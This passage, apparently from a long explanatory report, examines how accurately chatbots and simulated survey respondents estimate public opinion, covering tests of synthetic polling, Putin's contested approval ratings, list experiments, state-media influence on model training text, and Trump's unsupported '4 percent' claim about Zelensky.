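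The study by Bisbee and colleagues also shows that accurate averages can hide other errors. Their simulated Americans rated political groups about as warmly on average as real ones did. But when the researchers used the simulated data to estimate how people's characteristics relate to those ratings, 48% of the relationships differed significantly from the real ones and 32% pointed the opposite way, according to *Synthetic respondents*, a catalogue of such studies. The results also changed between versions of the model, so a researcher who repeated the exercise later could get a different answer even if public opinion hadn't changed.

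Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' errors come partly from having to act as survey respondents. They gave five models questions from American opinion surveys, two international surveys (the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey), and a new survey about which books people would like to read. For each question, the model had to match the answers of a particular group, such as Republicans or the people of one country, once by stating percentages and once by writing out 30 individual answers. For some models, the researchers also recorded the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. The figures below are average total variation distances.

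| Model | States percentages | Writes out 30 answers | Internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.6% | 32.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 22.9% | 27.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4% | 32.8% | 49.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25.4% | 30.9% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.1% | 31.8% | 45.5% |

Every model did best when it stated percentages. An even split across the answers would have scored 36.3%, which is better than the models' internal probabilities, the measure many earlier studies had used. Written-out answers did worse partly by chance, since 30 answers are a small sample. But internal probabilities were inaccurate even in a simple test where the prompt specified exactly how often a biased coin lands heads.

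The models did better when they stated percentages, but they were still not very accurate. On the American and book questions, GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 20.4%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary people guessing how others had answered. Meister and colleagues remark that nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about each other.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, repeated the comparison on 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, GPT-4o mini directly estimated how the group's answers were split, and separately answered the question 20 times as a member of the group. The direct estimate was closer to the real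 split in 77% of the 1,680 cases. It was also closer to the group's average answer, by about a tenth of the answer scale.

In many cases, all 20 simulated people gave the same answer. This can happen even when the model has a fair idea of the group's opinions. If it has learned that 60% of moderate women support a policy, and it is asked 20 times what a moderate woman would say, choosing the most likely answer each time produces 100% support.

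In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 language models before and after the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The training made the models better at predicting answers to questions on which people largely agree, but worse on questions that divide people most. The researchers' explanation is that the training rewards a single best answer, which is useful in an assistant but makes it harder to reproduce the range of opinion in a divided country.

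These findings are mildly good news for officials, because asking a chatbot an ordinary question produces a direct estimate, which is usually more accurate than one based on simulated citizens. Consultancies that sell thousands of simulated citizens may be offering less accurate results, even though their product looks more like a poll.

### Which countries and groups come out worst

SimBench has the widest coverage of these tests, with 45 models, 20 datasets and participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, the main regional surveys of Africa and Latin America. Its score measures how much better a model does than an even split:

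100 × (1 − model's distance from the survey / even split's distance from the survey)

In the invented example above, the even split is 15% away from the survey. The direct estimate would score 100 × (1 − 7/15), or about 53, and the simulated respondents would score −173. SimBench instead divides by the average for the whole dataset, to avoid extreme values. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, so the much stronger models of late 2026 may well score higher. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference.

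The models predicted the answers of particular groups less accurately than those of a whole population. The score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men or women. These drops are probably upper limits, because Hu and colleagues deliberately picked questions that divide such groups. Gong and colleagues found the largest errors for conservatives. In Morris and colleagues' simulation, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model made both parties too moderate. Those errors partly cancelled out in the national figures.

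A foreign leader's core supporters often belong to a religious or political group. A chatbot could get Maduro's national rating about right and still misjudge the Chavistas, who were the most likely to resist an American operation.

There is less evidence on countries other than the United States. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) points out that nearly all simulations of elections deal with the American two-party system. Von der Heyde (2025) ran the largest European test, *United in Diversity?*, with Anna-Carolina Haensch, Alexander Wenz and Bolei Ma. The team described 26,047 eligible voters from a 2023 survey covering all 27 EU countries to GPT-4 Turbo, including each person's age, job, ideology and trust in the EU. They asked the model to predict whether each person would vote in the European Parliament elections of June 2024, and for which party.

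The model predicted an average turnout of 83%, when the real average was 49%. It picked the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and its estimates of parties' vote shares were off by 7 to 15 points on average. Predictions were better for Western countries with widely spoken languages and worst for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Writing the prompt in the local language did not reliably help, and German and Swedish prompts produced less accurate vote share estimates than English ones. Predictions were even worse without information about people's political attitudes.

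Turnout is a hard test because people often say they will vote and then don't. But the size of the error is a reason for caution about any question on what people will do. A model that predicts 83% of Europeans will vote might also overestimate how many would join a protest or take up arms.

*Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT's simulations with American, German and Chinese data and found that GPT simulated opinions much less accurately than vote choice. Knowing someone's party helps a lot in predicting their vote, but less in predicting their views on immigration or individual freedom.

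Wang's own study examined what information a model uses when it imitates the people of a country, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match in the pattern across countries and 0 is no relationship. When Wang gave the model only each respondent's gender and age, the typical correlation was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Further details such as education, income and politics did not consistently improve it.

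So the model was mostly applying a general impression of each country to everyone in it. That impression was fairly accurate for trust in the police, parliament and the courts, where correlations reached about 0.80. It was poor for health, income and how safe people feel, perhaps because people write less about how countries compare on those. When Wang put the wrong country name in the descriptions, the model was less accurate than when they included no country name.

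Wang got more accurate results without a language model, by estimating each country's average from the averages of its neighbours. The typical error was 5.6% of the answer scale, compared with 18% for the model. The two models Wang tested, versions of Qwen and Llama, are far smaller than the chatbots officials use, so the gap could be much narrower today. The neighbour method also doesn't work for questions about a particular leader. Surveys in Colombia and Brazil may suggest how much Venezuelans trust their courts, but not how many approve of Maduro.

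### When the model has already seen the answers

Most of these tests share a weakness called leakage. If a survey's results were online before the model's training cut-off, the model may be repeating them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, because the Cooperative Election Study data came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o mini's training text runs to October 2023.

A chatbot that repeats a good recent poll is useful to an official, but leakage makes the model look capable of estimating opinion where no poll exists. A high score on polls the model has already seen doesn't predict how well it will estimate the results of new ones. The most informative tests therefore use surveys carried out after the cut-off, with web search turned off.

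Morris and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The simulation did best on Trump's approval and voting intentions, which pollsters measure constantly, and worst on awareness of the Venezuela raid, which happened after GPT-5.4's training. These results aren't proof, because responses to new events are also harder to predict from someone's party. Adding current news to each simulated person's prompt made the results worse on most questions. The simulated people used the national picture in the news as a guide to their own answers, so their views converged. A separate correction that moved the totals halfway towards a direct estimate improved the results, especially on recent events.

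In the European election test, the researchers asked for predictions before the vote, so the model could not have already seen the result, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024). The test's poor results are therefore more informative than a good score on an old survey would be.

Even a survey that is new to the model can be an easy test if opinion has hardly changed. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the overall result of a survey question in a European country and had them predict how groups such as young people or graduates had answered. On one set of recent surveys, where most questions repeated ones from earlier years, their predictions were off by 3.7% to 3.9%. Using the national figure for every group was off by 5.1%. Assuming that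 each group differed from the national figure by as much as it had last time was off by 4.1%, so the Claude models were only slightly better than a method that needs no AI.

These are the most accurate results in any of the tests described here, and Imam, whose company sells a competing model, had no reason to flatter Claude. But they don't settle whether officials can rely on chatbots for this question. Imam chose these surveys because they took place after the release of the model underlying the company's product, but Claude's training data may still have included them. The Claude models also started from the national figure, which is what an official asking about a foreign leader wants to know.

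A convincing test for that official would involve asking current chatbots, without search, for the approval ratings of perhaps 50 leaders, and comparing the answers with polls published afterwards. It would also check whether the answers were closer to those polls than each leader's last published rating before the cut-off. If they weren't, the official might as well look up the old rating. None of the studies above ran such a test.

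### The case for simulation, and what pollsters reply

Supporters of simulation point to the difficulties of ordinary polling. Morris and colleagues estimate that only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans who get a pollster's call or text complete the interview. A model can answer thousands of questions for very little money and without fatigue. Gong and colleagues argue that this could bring issue polling to candidates and local governments that can't afford it now. They also found that the question and the group partly predict how accurate direct estimates are, so a pollster could use the model where it tends to do well and interview people elsewhere.

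The method works best when there is real data to correct it. Meister and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested improved when the prompt included five similar questions with the group's true answers. Another approach scales the simulated result using a past election. If a simulation gave a party 30% in an election where it won 20%, the correction factor is 20/30, so a simulated 27% in the next election becomes a forecast of 18%.

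*Matching-LLM* (2024) applied corrections of this kind to the German election of February 2025, using 3,965 voter profiles and the 2017 and 2021 results. The forecast, completed before the vote, correctly predicted the leading party in 14 of the 16 states. It gave the Social Democrats 19.55%, close to the 19.05% of seats they won. That comparison slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, because parties below Germany's 5% threshold usually get no seats, so the others get a larger share of seats than of votes.

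Such corrections are only as accurate as the data they use. Correcting a simulation of Venezuela with the official result of the July 2024 election would have raised the estimate of Maduro's support, moving it away from what the published tallies showed. Trustworthy data for these corrections is often missing in the countries where polling is hardest and a cheap substitute would be most valuable.

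Companies that sell simulated respondents object that academics have been testing the wrong product. Naxion's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* argues that most independent tests use respondents that researchers built themselves with a general-purpose model, which almost guarantees disappointing results. This criticism is fair of the older studies. But Naxion also concedes that vendors rarely let outsiders test their systems, and that the best systems may not be much better than the published research suggests. Buyers therefore have to rely mostly on vendors' own claims.

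Most pollsters who have taken a position accept simulated respondents as an aid but not as a replacement for surveys. Rothschild and colleagues, in their report for AAPOR, consider replacement the riskiest of these uses of AI. They warn that simulated answers tend to be too uniform, particularly for marginalised groups and emotionally charged subjects, which would surely include a foreign invasion.

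The polling company Verian rejects simulated samples for public policy work. Its *What is “Synthetic Sample”* argues that they can hide biases and miss changes of opinion on fast-moving issues. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice-president for methods, said in May 2026 that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Gallup, however, has begun researching whether the technology could work for its business, Morris and colleagues report. Pollsters have an interest in defending interviews, though several could also make money by selling simulated samples, which are cheaper.

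AAPOR has concentrated on disclosure. Its *Code of Ethics* (2026) reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data from people and requires researchers to identify any AI-generated cases in what is presented as a study of public opinion. The changes described in AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) also call for researchers to explain how they created an artificial sample and to report the number of human responses behind each estimate. An official who receives a figure for a foreign leader's popularity can ask how many human responses it is based on. If there are none, the figure is a model's prediction, regardless of how many simulated citizens were used to produce it.

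## Putin's approval rating: guarded answers and state media

The tests above measure how closely a chatbot's answers match polls, but in Russia the polls themselves are disputed. Most Russians tell interviewers that they approve of Vladimir Putin, and observers have argued for more than a decade about how many of them mean it. A chatbot could therefore repeat Putin's rating accurately and still mislead an official. Its training text also includes a great deal of material from governments that want their leaders to look popular, and from opponents who want them to look unpopular.

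### What Russian pollsters report

The most cited figures come from the Levada Center, a Moscow firm that the Russian government designated a "foreign agent" in 2016. The Kyiv Independent describes it as the last pollster in Russia that the government does not control outright. In September 2026, 80% of respondents approved of Putin's work as president, according to Інше ТВ's *Чверть росіян відчувають гордість від війни* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a talk by Levada's Alexei Levinson. The report gives 89% for September 2025, while The Kyiv Independent gives 87%, so these second-hand figures may be off by a point or two. Levada Center's *Рейтинги ноября 2026 года* (2026) reports that ratings of the authorities had improved slightly over the previous few months.

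Levada's interviewers visit people at home. For a typical survey, in June 2025, they questioned 1,604 adults in 137 municipalities, according to the Levada Center. By the formula given earlier, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 points when approval is 80%. The interviewers ask whether respondents on the whole approve or disapprove of Putin's work as president, according to Levada Center's *Рейтинги ноября 2025 года* (2025). The question has no middle option, so lukewarm supporters count the same as devoted ones. In the November survey, 84% approved, 12% disapproved and the rest gave no answer.

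Other questions and other pollsters give very different numbers.

| Measure | Pollster | Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Levada | September 2026 | 80% | Інше ТВ |
| Approval | VTsIOM, a state pollster | 16–22 November 2026 | 72.3% | Vedomosti |
| Putin does the job well | Public Opinion Foundation (FOM) | 20–22 November 2026 | 73% | TASS |
| Trust, asked directly | FOM | 20–22 November 2026 | 71% | TASS |
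| Country is going in the right direction | Levada | November 2026 | 57% | Levada Center |
| Trust, without prompting | Levada | June 2025 | 48% | Levada Center |
| Trust, without prompting | VTsIOM | Early April 2026 | 29.5% | Charter 97 |

For the unprompted question, the interviewer asks people to name politicians they trust and doesn't mention Putin. Levinson describes it in *Putin's Ratings in 2018, a Sign of Things to Come?* (Dmitrieva, 2018) as a request for five or six names. People who forget to mention Putin, or who don't want to list anyone, do not count as trusting him. In Levada's survey, 48% named Putin, which looks low beside his approval rating but is well above the 19% who named the next politician on the list, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin.

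Both state and opposition news outlets mix up these measures. The Russian state agency TASS, in *Putin trusted by 71% respondents in Russian presidential approval poll*, gives the share who trust Putin as his "approval rating". The opposition site Charter 97, in *Russia Has Stopped Publishing Putin's Actual Approval Rating* (2026), does the same with the 29.5% who named him without prompting. A chatbot could therefore cite a source for an approval rating of either 71% or 29.5%.

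### Reasons to believe the rating, and reasons to doubt it

Levada's figure can fall, which is one reason to take it seriously. It dropped five points to 74% in June 2026, the steepest decline since Putin announced a mobilisation in September 2022, according to NV's *Putin’s approval slides 5 percentage points in one month* (2026). The Levada Center notes that the public mood had worsened that summer amid drone attacks and petrol problems. If people said they approved of Putin only because they thought they had to, such troubles should have made less difference.

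Other measures fell too. By early May 2026, Levada's rating had dropped from 86% to 79%, FOM's from 79% to 73% and VTsIOM's from 75% to between 65% and 69%, according to Re: Russia's *How Much Has The Bubble of Support Deflated?*. Carnegie Endowment's *How Authentic is Putin’s Approval Rating?* (2015) made a similar argument when Levada's rating stood at 89%, noting that Putin's popularity had been similarly high three times before and that several indicators had changed together.

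Russians also give pollsters many answers that are unwelcome to the government. In 2026, 56% told Gallup that their standard of living was getting worse, the highest share it has recorded. But complaining about prices is safer than criticising the president by name. Levinson said in the same talk that people answer the question about the country's direction more freely than the one about Putin. Some of the gap between the two results may reflect sincere opinion, since people can like a president and blame those below him. In July 2026, 74% approved of Putin, 63% of Mishustin and 52% of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, according to NeMoskva (2026).

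NeMoskva also cites analysts who warn that it is unsafe for Russians to answer interviewers' questions. Opponents of Putin may therefore refuse to take part or lie in their answers.

The behaviour of the state pollster, VTsIOM, gives further grounds for suspicion. Putin's approval rating in its polls fell 12.2 points to 65.6% between late December 2025 and late April 2026, and in May the firm announced a change of method, according to The Kyiv Independent's *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology* (2026). Re: Russia reports that the rating then rebounded. VTsIOM also stopped updating its figures for unprompted trust in Putin, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian pollster stops publishing Putin's 'open trust' figures as ratings slide*.

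*Putin's Approval Rating Was Falling. Then His Pollsters Changed Methodology*, a post on Mikhail Khodorkovsky's blog, argues that the new face-to-face interviews reach too many older people who depend on the state, and that people are more cautious with a stranger at the door than on the phone. Khodorkovsky is a leading opponent of Putin, but the argument is plausible, and it also applies to Levada's face-to-face polls. In April 2026, Levada, an independent firm, put approval at 79%, about 13 points above the state pollster's telephone figure, so official tampering can't be the main reason Putin's ratings are high.

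Komin, an analyst quoted by The Kyiv Independent, advises against trusting the exact figures but considers the trends more reliable. That holds only if respondents' fear of voicing disapproval stays constant. Suppose 60% of Russians really approve of Putin and half of the others say they do, so the poll shows 80%. If only 35% of the others later say they approve, perhaps because criticism has become more common, the poll shows 60 + 0.35 × 40 = 74%, a six-point fall even though nobody has changed their mind about him.

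### Why hidden opinion makes reactions hard to predict

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for this kind of safe public answer. His interest went beyond polling errors, because people who hide their views also hide them from each other, so opponents of a government may not know how many they are.

Ten people might all privately oppose a ruler, but each will say so only if enough others already have. The first needs nobody else, the second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person speaks out, so a poll shows 90% approval. If the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one other, that person speaks out too. That makes two, so the third speaks, then the fourth, until all ten have and approval falls to zero.

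Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. It means that an official couldn't predict how people would react to a coup or a lost war from an accurate estimate of private opinion alone. Their reaction would also depend on what they believe about their neighbours, and Russians may be as guarded with their neighbours as the Venezuelans in Gold Glove's survey were.

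High approval is also a poor guide to what people would accept from the leader. Among young Russians, 85 to 88% would support a decision by Putin to end the war in Ukraine, according to Levinson's talk in Інше ТВ. If Putin also returned the captured territories, their support would fall to between 43% and 50%, and support among people over 65 would be only 25 to 30%. A chatbot would have no good basis for concluding from 80% approval that Russians would back any peace Putin signed.

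### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people express support or opposition without revealing it to the interviewer. The researcher divides respondents into two groups at random. Each person in the first group sees a list of three public figures and says how many, but not which, they approve of. The second group does the same with the president added to the list. Because the groups are random, they should have much the same opinion of the first three figures, so any difference between their average counts must come from approval of the president.

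Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

| Number of figures approved of | Three-name list | Same list plus the president |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% |
| 1 | 45% | 27% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | – | 2% |
| Average | 1.20 | 1.86 |

The first average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.20, and the same calculation gives 1.86 for the second. The difference is 0.66, so an estimated 66% of people approve of the president. If 80% of a similar sample say they approve when asked directly, the 14-point gap is an estimate of preference falsification.

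This protection makes the result less precise because answers about the other three figures add random variation and each group contains only half of the sample. In this example, the margin of error is 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points for a direct question to all 2,000 people. A list experiment would need roughly 14 times as many people to match the direct question's precision.

Anyone in the second group who approves of nobody on the list is still exposed, because answering "0" reveals that they don't approve of the president. If they say "1" to be safe, the estimate of support will be too high. Researchers call this a floor effect and try to limit it by including at least one figure whom most people like.

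List experiments can also err in the other direction, which is called artificial deflation. People may count less carefully when a list is longer, so adding any name could make the count too low. Researchers check for this with a placebo experiment, in which the extra item is something people have no reason to lie about. If 90% of people say they like the item when asked directly but the list experiment gives 80%, the 10-point gap comes from the method rather than from fear. If the same gap applied to the president in the example, the corrected estimate would be 76%, and most of the apparent falsification would disappear.

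A list experiment cannot correct for people who refuse the interview. Suppose 65% of a country supports the president, and 30% of supporters agree to be interviewed, compared with 20% of everyone else. Supporters would then make up about 74% of the sample, so a list experiment would overstate support by about nine points even if every respondent answered honestly.

### List experiments on Putin and on China's Communist Party

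In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues applied the method to Putin in early 2015, when his rating was near its peak after the annexation of Crimea. They added his name to a list of past leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin) and to a list of current politicians. They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 points of the share who approved of him when asked directly. They found little sign of floor effects, and their placebo tests suggested that the method might slightly understate support. They concluded that Putin's ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

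The same group repeated the experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022 and published the results as *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). The new estimates put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the direct polls, but placebo tests again showed that the method artificially lowered the estimates, which probably explained much of the gap. The group was less certain this time, but judged that on balance the results were consistent with Putin being about as popular as the polls suggested.

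The second paper is therefore easy to misreport. An article or chatbot could quote its lower estimates accurately but present them as proof that up to a fifth of Russians were lying, leaving out the paper's reason for not drawing that conclusion. Both sets of experiments predate the declines of 2026 and most of the war, so they cannot establish how much of today's 80% approval is sincere.

The gap in China is much larger. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports two survey experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party. More than 90% of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but support in the list experiments was between 50% and 70%, or 20 to 40 points lower. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression discourages about 40% of Chinese citizens from protesting against the government.

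Carter, Carter and Schick consider even the 50 to 70% an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list either. The Russian findings give a reason to doubt that. If adding any item lowers the count by 10 points or so, some of the gap in China isn't due to fear, and true support could be higher than the lists indicate. But an effect as large as the one in Russia could hardly explain the whole gap. Direct questions very probably exaggerate support for the party by a wide margin, while they may exaggerate Putin's only modestly, so an official can't correct every autocrat's rating by the same amount.

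### State media in the training text

A chatbot learns about these leaders from whatever text its developer could collect, and governments publish a lot of text that is free to read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traced this influence in six studies, five of them about China.

The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of the country's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched for long passages of the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched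 ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking official websites.

Companies don't publish their models' training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of phrases distinctive of the Chinese state's text. The models completed 3 to 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general, so they had probably seen the state's text in training.

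Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training on Chinese documents to Llama 2, a model whose inner workings are open to researchers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news about similar events had a weaker effect, and random Chinese web pages had the weakest. The original model's answer was that China is an autocratic country. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is not an autocratic country but a democracy.

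This is the paper's strongest causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the training text. But they added that text at the end of training, to a small model with little Chinese in its earlier data. The effect could be weaker in a large commercial model, where such articles are mixed in with far more text of other kinds.

The commercial models showed the pattern the explanation predicts. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in English and in Chinese, translated the answers into one language, and had nine assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose it about half the time, as they would have by guessing. The 75.3% figure measures only how often the Chinese answer was more favourable,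 so many of the differences could have been slight.

The result also held for real users' questions about Xi and the party. When an AI judge compared the answers, larger models had a stronger slant than smaller ones. GPT-4o's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China 84.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Asking in Chinese also made several models more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

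The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models were to its government in the local language than in English. Russia did not qualify because too many Russian speakers live in other countries. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that a question about Putin might get a warmer answer in Russian than in English.

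These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated several of them with newer models. All of these still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and they reproduced the state's phrases far more often than the older models did. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the extra favourability in the local language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. That is very strong for a comparison between countries, but it doesn't prove that state media are the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. The training experiment makes that explanation more credible than the correlation alone does.

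Chatbots may be especially exposed to state media in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. An analyst who asks in the local language to learn local opinion may get the government's view instead. Unlike pages planted for chatbots to find, state media can affect their answers without being aimed at them. The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and the models were trained on them along with other web text.

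### How models from different countries describe leaders

Two other projects measured models' attitudes to individual politicians. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), Piedrahita and colleagues adapted pollsters' questions about leaders, put them to language models in English and Mandarin, and combined the replies into a favourability score for each leader. The models generally favoured democratic leaders but were more favourable to authoritarian ones in Mandarin than in English. They also often named authoritarian figures when asked for role models, even when the question was not about politics.

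Buyl and colleagues used a less direct method in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They asked each model to describe many political figures, without requesting an opinion, and then to rate how positive its own description was. The details in a description can show a favorable or unfavorable attitude even when the model gives no opinion. Models described Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms, more positively in Chinese, and Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong publisher and critic of Beijing, more positively in English.

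The developer's country also mattered. Western and non-Western models assessed prominent people in geopolitical conflicts differently, even in the same language. More recently, Messing found that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both English and Chinese. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Asking DeepSeek in English therefore does not avoid the slant. It is harder to establish why the models differ, because their developers use different training text, give them different instructions and must obey different laws.

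Buyl and colleagues do not treat any of these positions as neutral, and officials shouldn't either. An unfavorable description of a foreign leader in English also reflects the texts the chatbot was trained on, even if most of what those texts report is true.

### A model's opinion and its estimate of the public's

All these studies measure how warmly a model itself writes about a leader or government. An official who asks how popular a leader is wants to know how many citizens approve. A chatbot can condemn Putin's invasion of Ukraine and still correctly report that 80% of Levada's respondents approve of him. It can also praise a president while correctly reporting that the president is losing every poll. Piedrahita and colleagues' score is easy to mistake for an estimate of public approval because it uses pollsters' questions, but it measures how a model rates a leader when it answers for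 itself.

A model's attitude toward a leader could still affect its estimate of public opinion, but the evidence for this is thin. None of the three projects asked models both to judge a leader and to estimate the leader's approval rating at home. The nearest evidence is the American test in the previous section, where all nine models overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity. A bias in favor of Harris could explain this, but it would presumably also have led the models to underestimate Trump's popularity, which they did not do consistently.

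A chatbot's opinion of a leader and its estimate of his support could also both be skewed without either causing the other. A state newspaper praises the president and, in the same article, reports that the whole nation stands behind him. A model trained on many such articles may become both more favourable to the president and more likely to overestimate his support. The official gets an inflated number either way, but in this case telling the chatbot to be neutral might change its tone without correcting the number.

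Researchers could easily test this by asking a model such as the retrained Llama, before and after training on the scripted articles, what share of Chinese people trust their government. If its tone became warmer but the number stayed the same, the slant would matter much less to officials who only want an estimate.

### Errors in both directions

A chatbot can overestimate an autocrat's popularity by repeating a poll figure that is too high because respondents were afraid to answer honestly. In China, the clearest case, more than 90% of people tell interviewers that they support the party, but actual support could be 20 or more points lower. The figure may come from a respectable academic survey with no connection to the government, so checking who paid for the poll would not reveal the problem.

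The opposite mistake is to assume that an autocrat must be hated. A model could infer that most Russians want Putin gone from Western reporting on Russia, which deals largely with the war, the arrests and the exiles, but the list experiments give little reason to think so. In September 2021, Putin's Levada rating was near its lowest, at 63%, according to Levinson's figures in Інше ТВ. Subtracting the 10 to 20 points that the lower list estimates suggest, without allowing for artificial deflation, still leaves 43 to 53% of Russians supporting him.

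Grok's reported answer about Maduro could have come from an assumption that every repressive ruler is deeply unpopular. That assumption would have been right about Venezuela and wrong about Russia, so an official could have checked whether Grok was using evidence by also asking about Putin. Another easy check would be to ask the question in both English and Russian. Different percentages would show that the language was affecting the estimate, but matching ones would be less informative because both might come from the same Levada poll.

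## Zelensky's "4 percent": loaded questions and chatbots that agree

Polls and training text can both mislead a chatbot, and so can the person asking. On 18 February 2025 Donald Trump told reporters at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida estate, that Volodymyr Zelensky was "down to 4% approval rating". He named no poll, and the White House did not reply to a request for one, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025). The next day the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) published a survey in which 57% of Ukrainians said they trusted Zelensky.

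Dale's *Fact check* for CNN explains that Trump was pressing Ukraine to hold a presidential election at the time. Ukraine's constitution does not allow national elections under martial law, which has been in force since Russia's invasion in 2022. Zelensky called the 4% figure Russian disinformation, according to KGTV's *Fact or Fiction*, which found no evidence for it. An official who believed the figure could easily have included it in a question to a chatbot, and the value of the answer would have depended on whether the chatbot corrected the figure.

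### What Ukrainians told pollsters

KIIS interviewed 1,000 people by telephone between 4 and 9 February, according to NikVesti's *Trust in Zelenskyy has increased*. Of those interviewed, 57% trusted Zelensky and 37% did not. Trust had risen from 52% in December 2024, as Balachuk and Romaniuk (2025) report in *57% of Ukrainians trust Zelenskyy*.

The usual KIIS question is "To what extent do you trust or do not trust Volodymyr Zelenskyy?" Interviewers read out four answers, from "completely do not trust" to "completely trust", and don't mention that he is the president. The institute's director, Grushetskyi (2026), explains this in *Dynamics of trust in President V. Zelenskyy*.

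A survey published on the same day as the KIIS result found that 63% approved of Zelensky's actions as president, according to The Kyiv Independent's *63% of Ukrainians approve of Zelensky as president, poll shows*. In a survey of 1,200 people by another Ukrainian firm, Rating Group, about two-thirds trusted him completely or somewhat, DW reported. Far fewer people said they would vote for him. *Trump–Zelensky*, from the Warsaw think tank OSW, cites two less reliable polls that gave him 16% and 23% of the vote. The 16%, still four times Trump's figure, came from a firm linked to a rival, the former president Petro Poroshenko, and assumed that the popular general Valerii Zaluzhnyi would run too.

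KIIS calls random mobile numbers in government-controlled territory, so it misses people under Russian occupation and those who fled abroad after the invasion. Even if these people were a quarter of all Ukrainians and none of them trusted Zelensky, the national figure would still be 0.75 × 57%, or about 43%.

Reluctance to criticise a wartime president doesn't explain the gap either. In January 2026 KIIS asked half of its respondents directly whether they trusted Zelensky, and 61% did. It asked the other half about an "imagined acquaintance" who could speak freely, and the figure was 53%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians continue to trust Zelenskyy* (2026). With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between these figures is about 8 points, so some or all of that difference could be due to chance.

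Trust in Zelensky rose after Trump's attack. KIIS measured it at 67% between 14 February and 4 March 2025, according to Ukrinform's *KIIS*, and at 69% later in March, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *How Zelensky's rating has changed in recent weeks* (2025). KIIS attributes the rise to a rally round the flag, in which people back their leader against outside pressure. The effect faded, and trust was 59% in December 2025. Only 10% of people in that month's survey wanted elections before a ceasefire, according to UNN's *Most Ukrainians support Zelenskyy and do not want elections before peace*.

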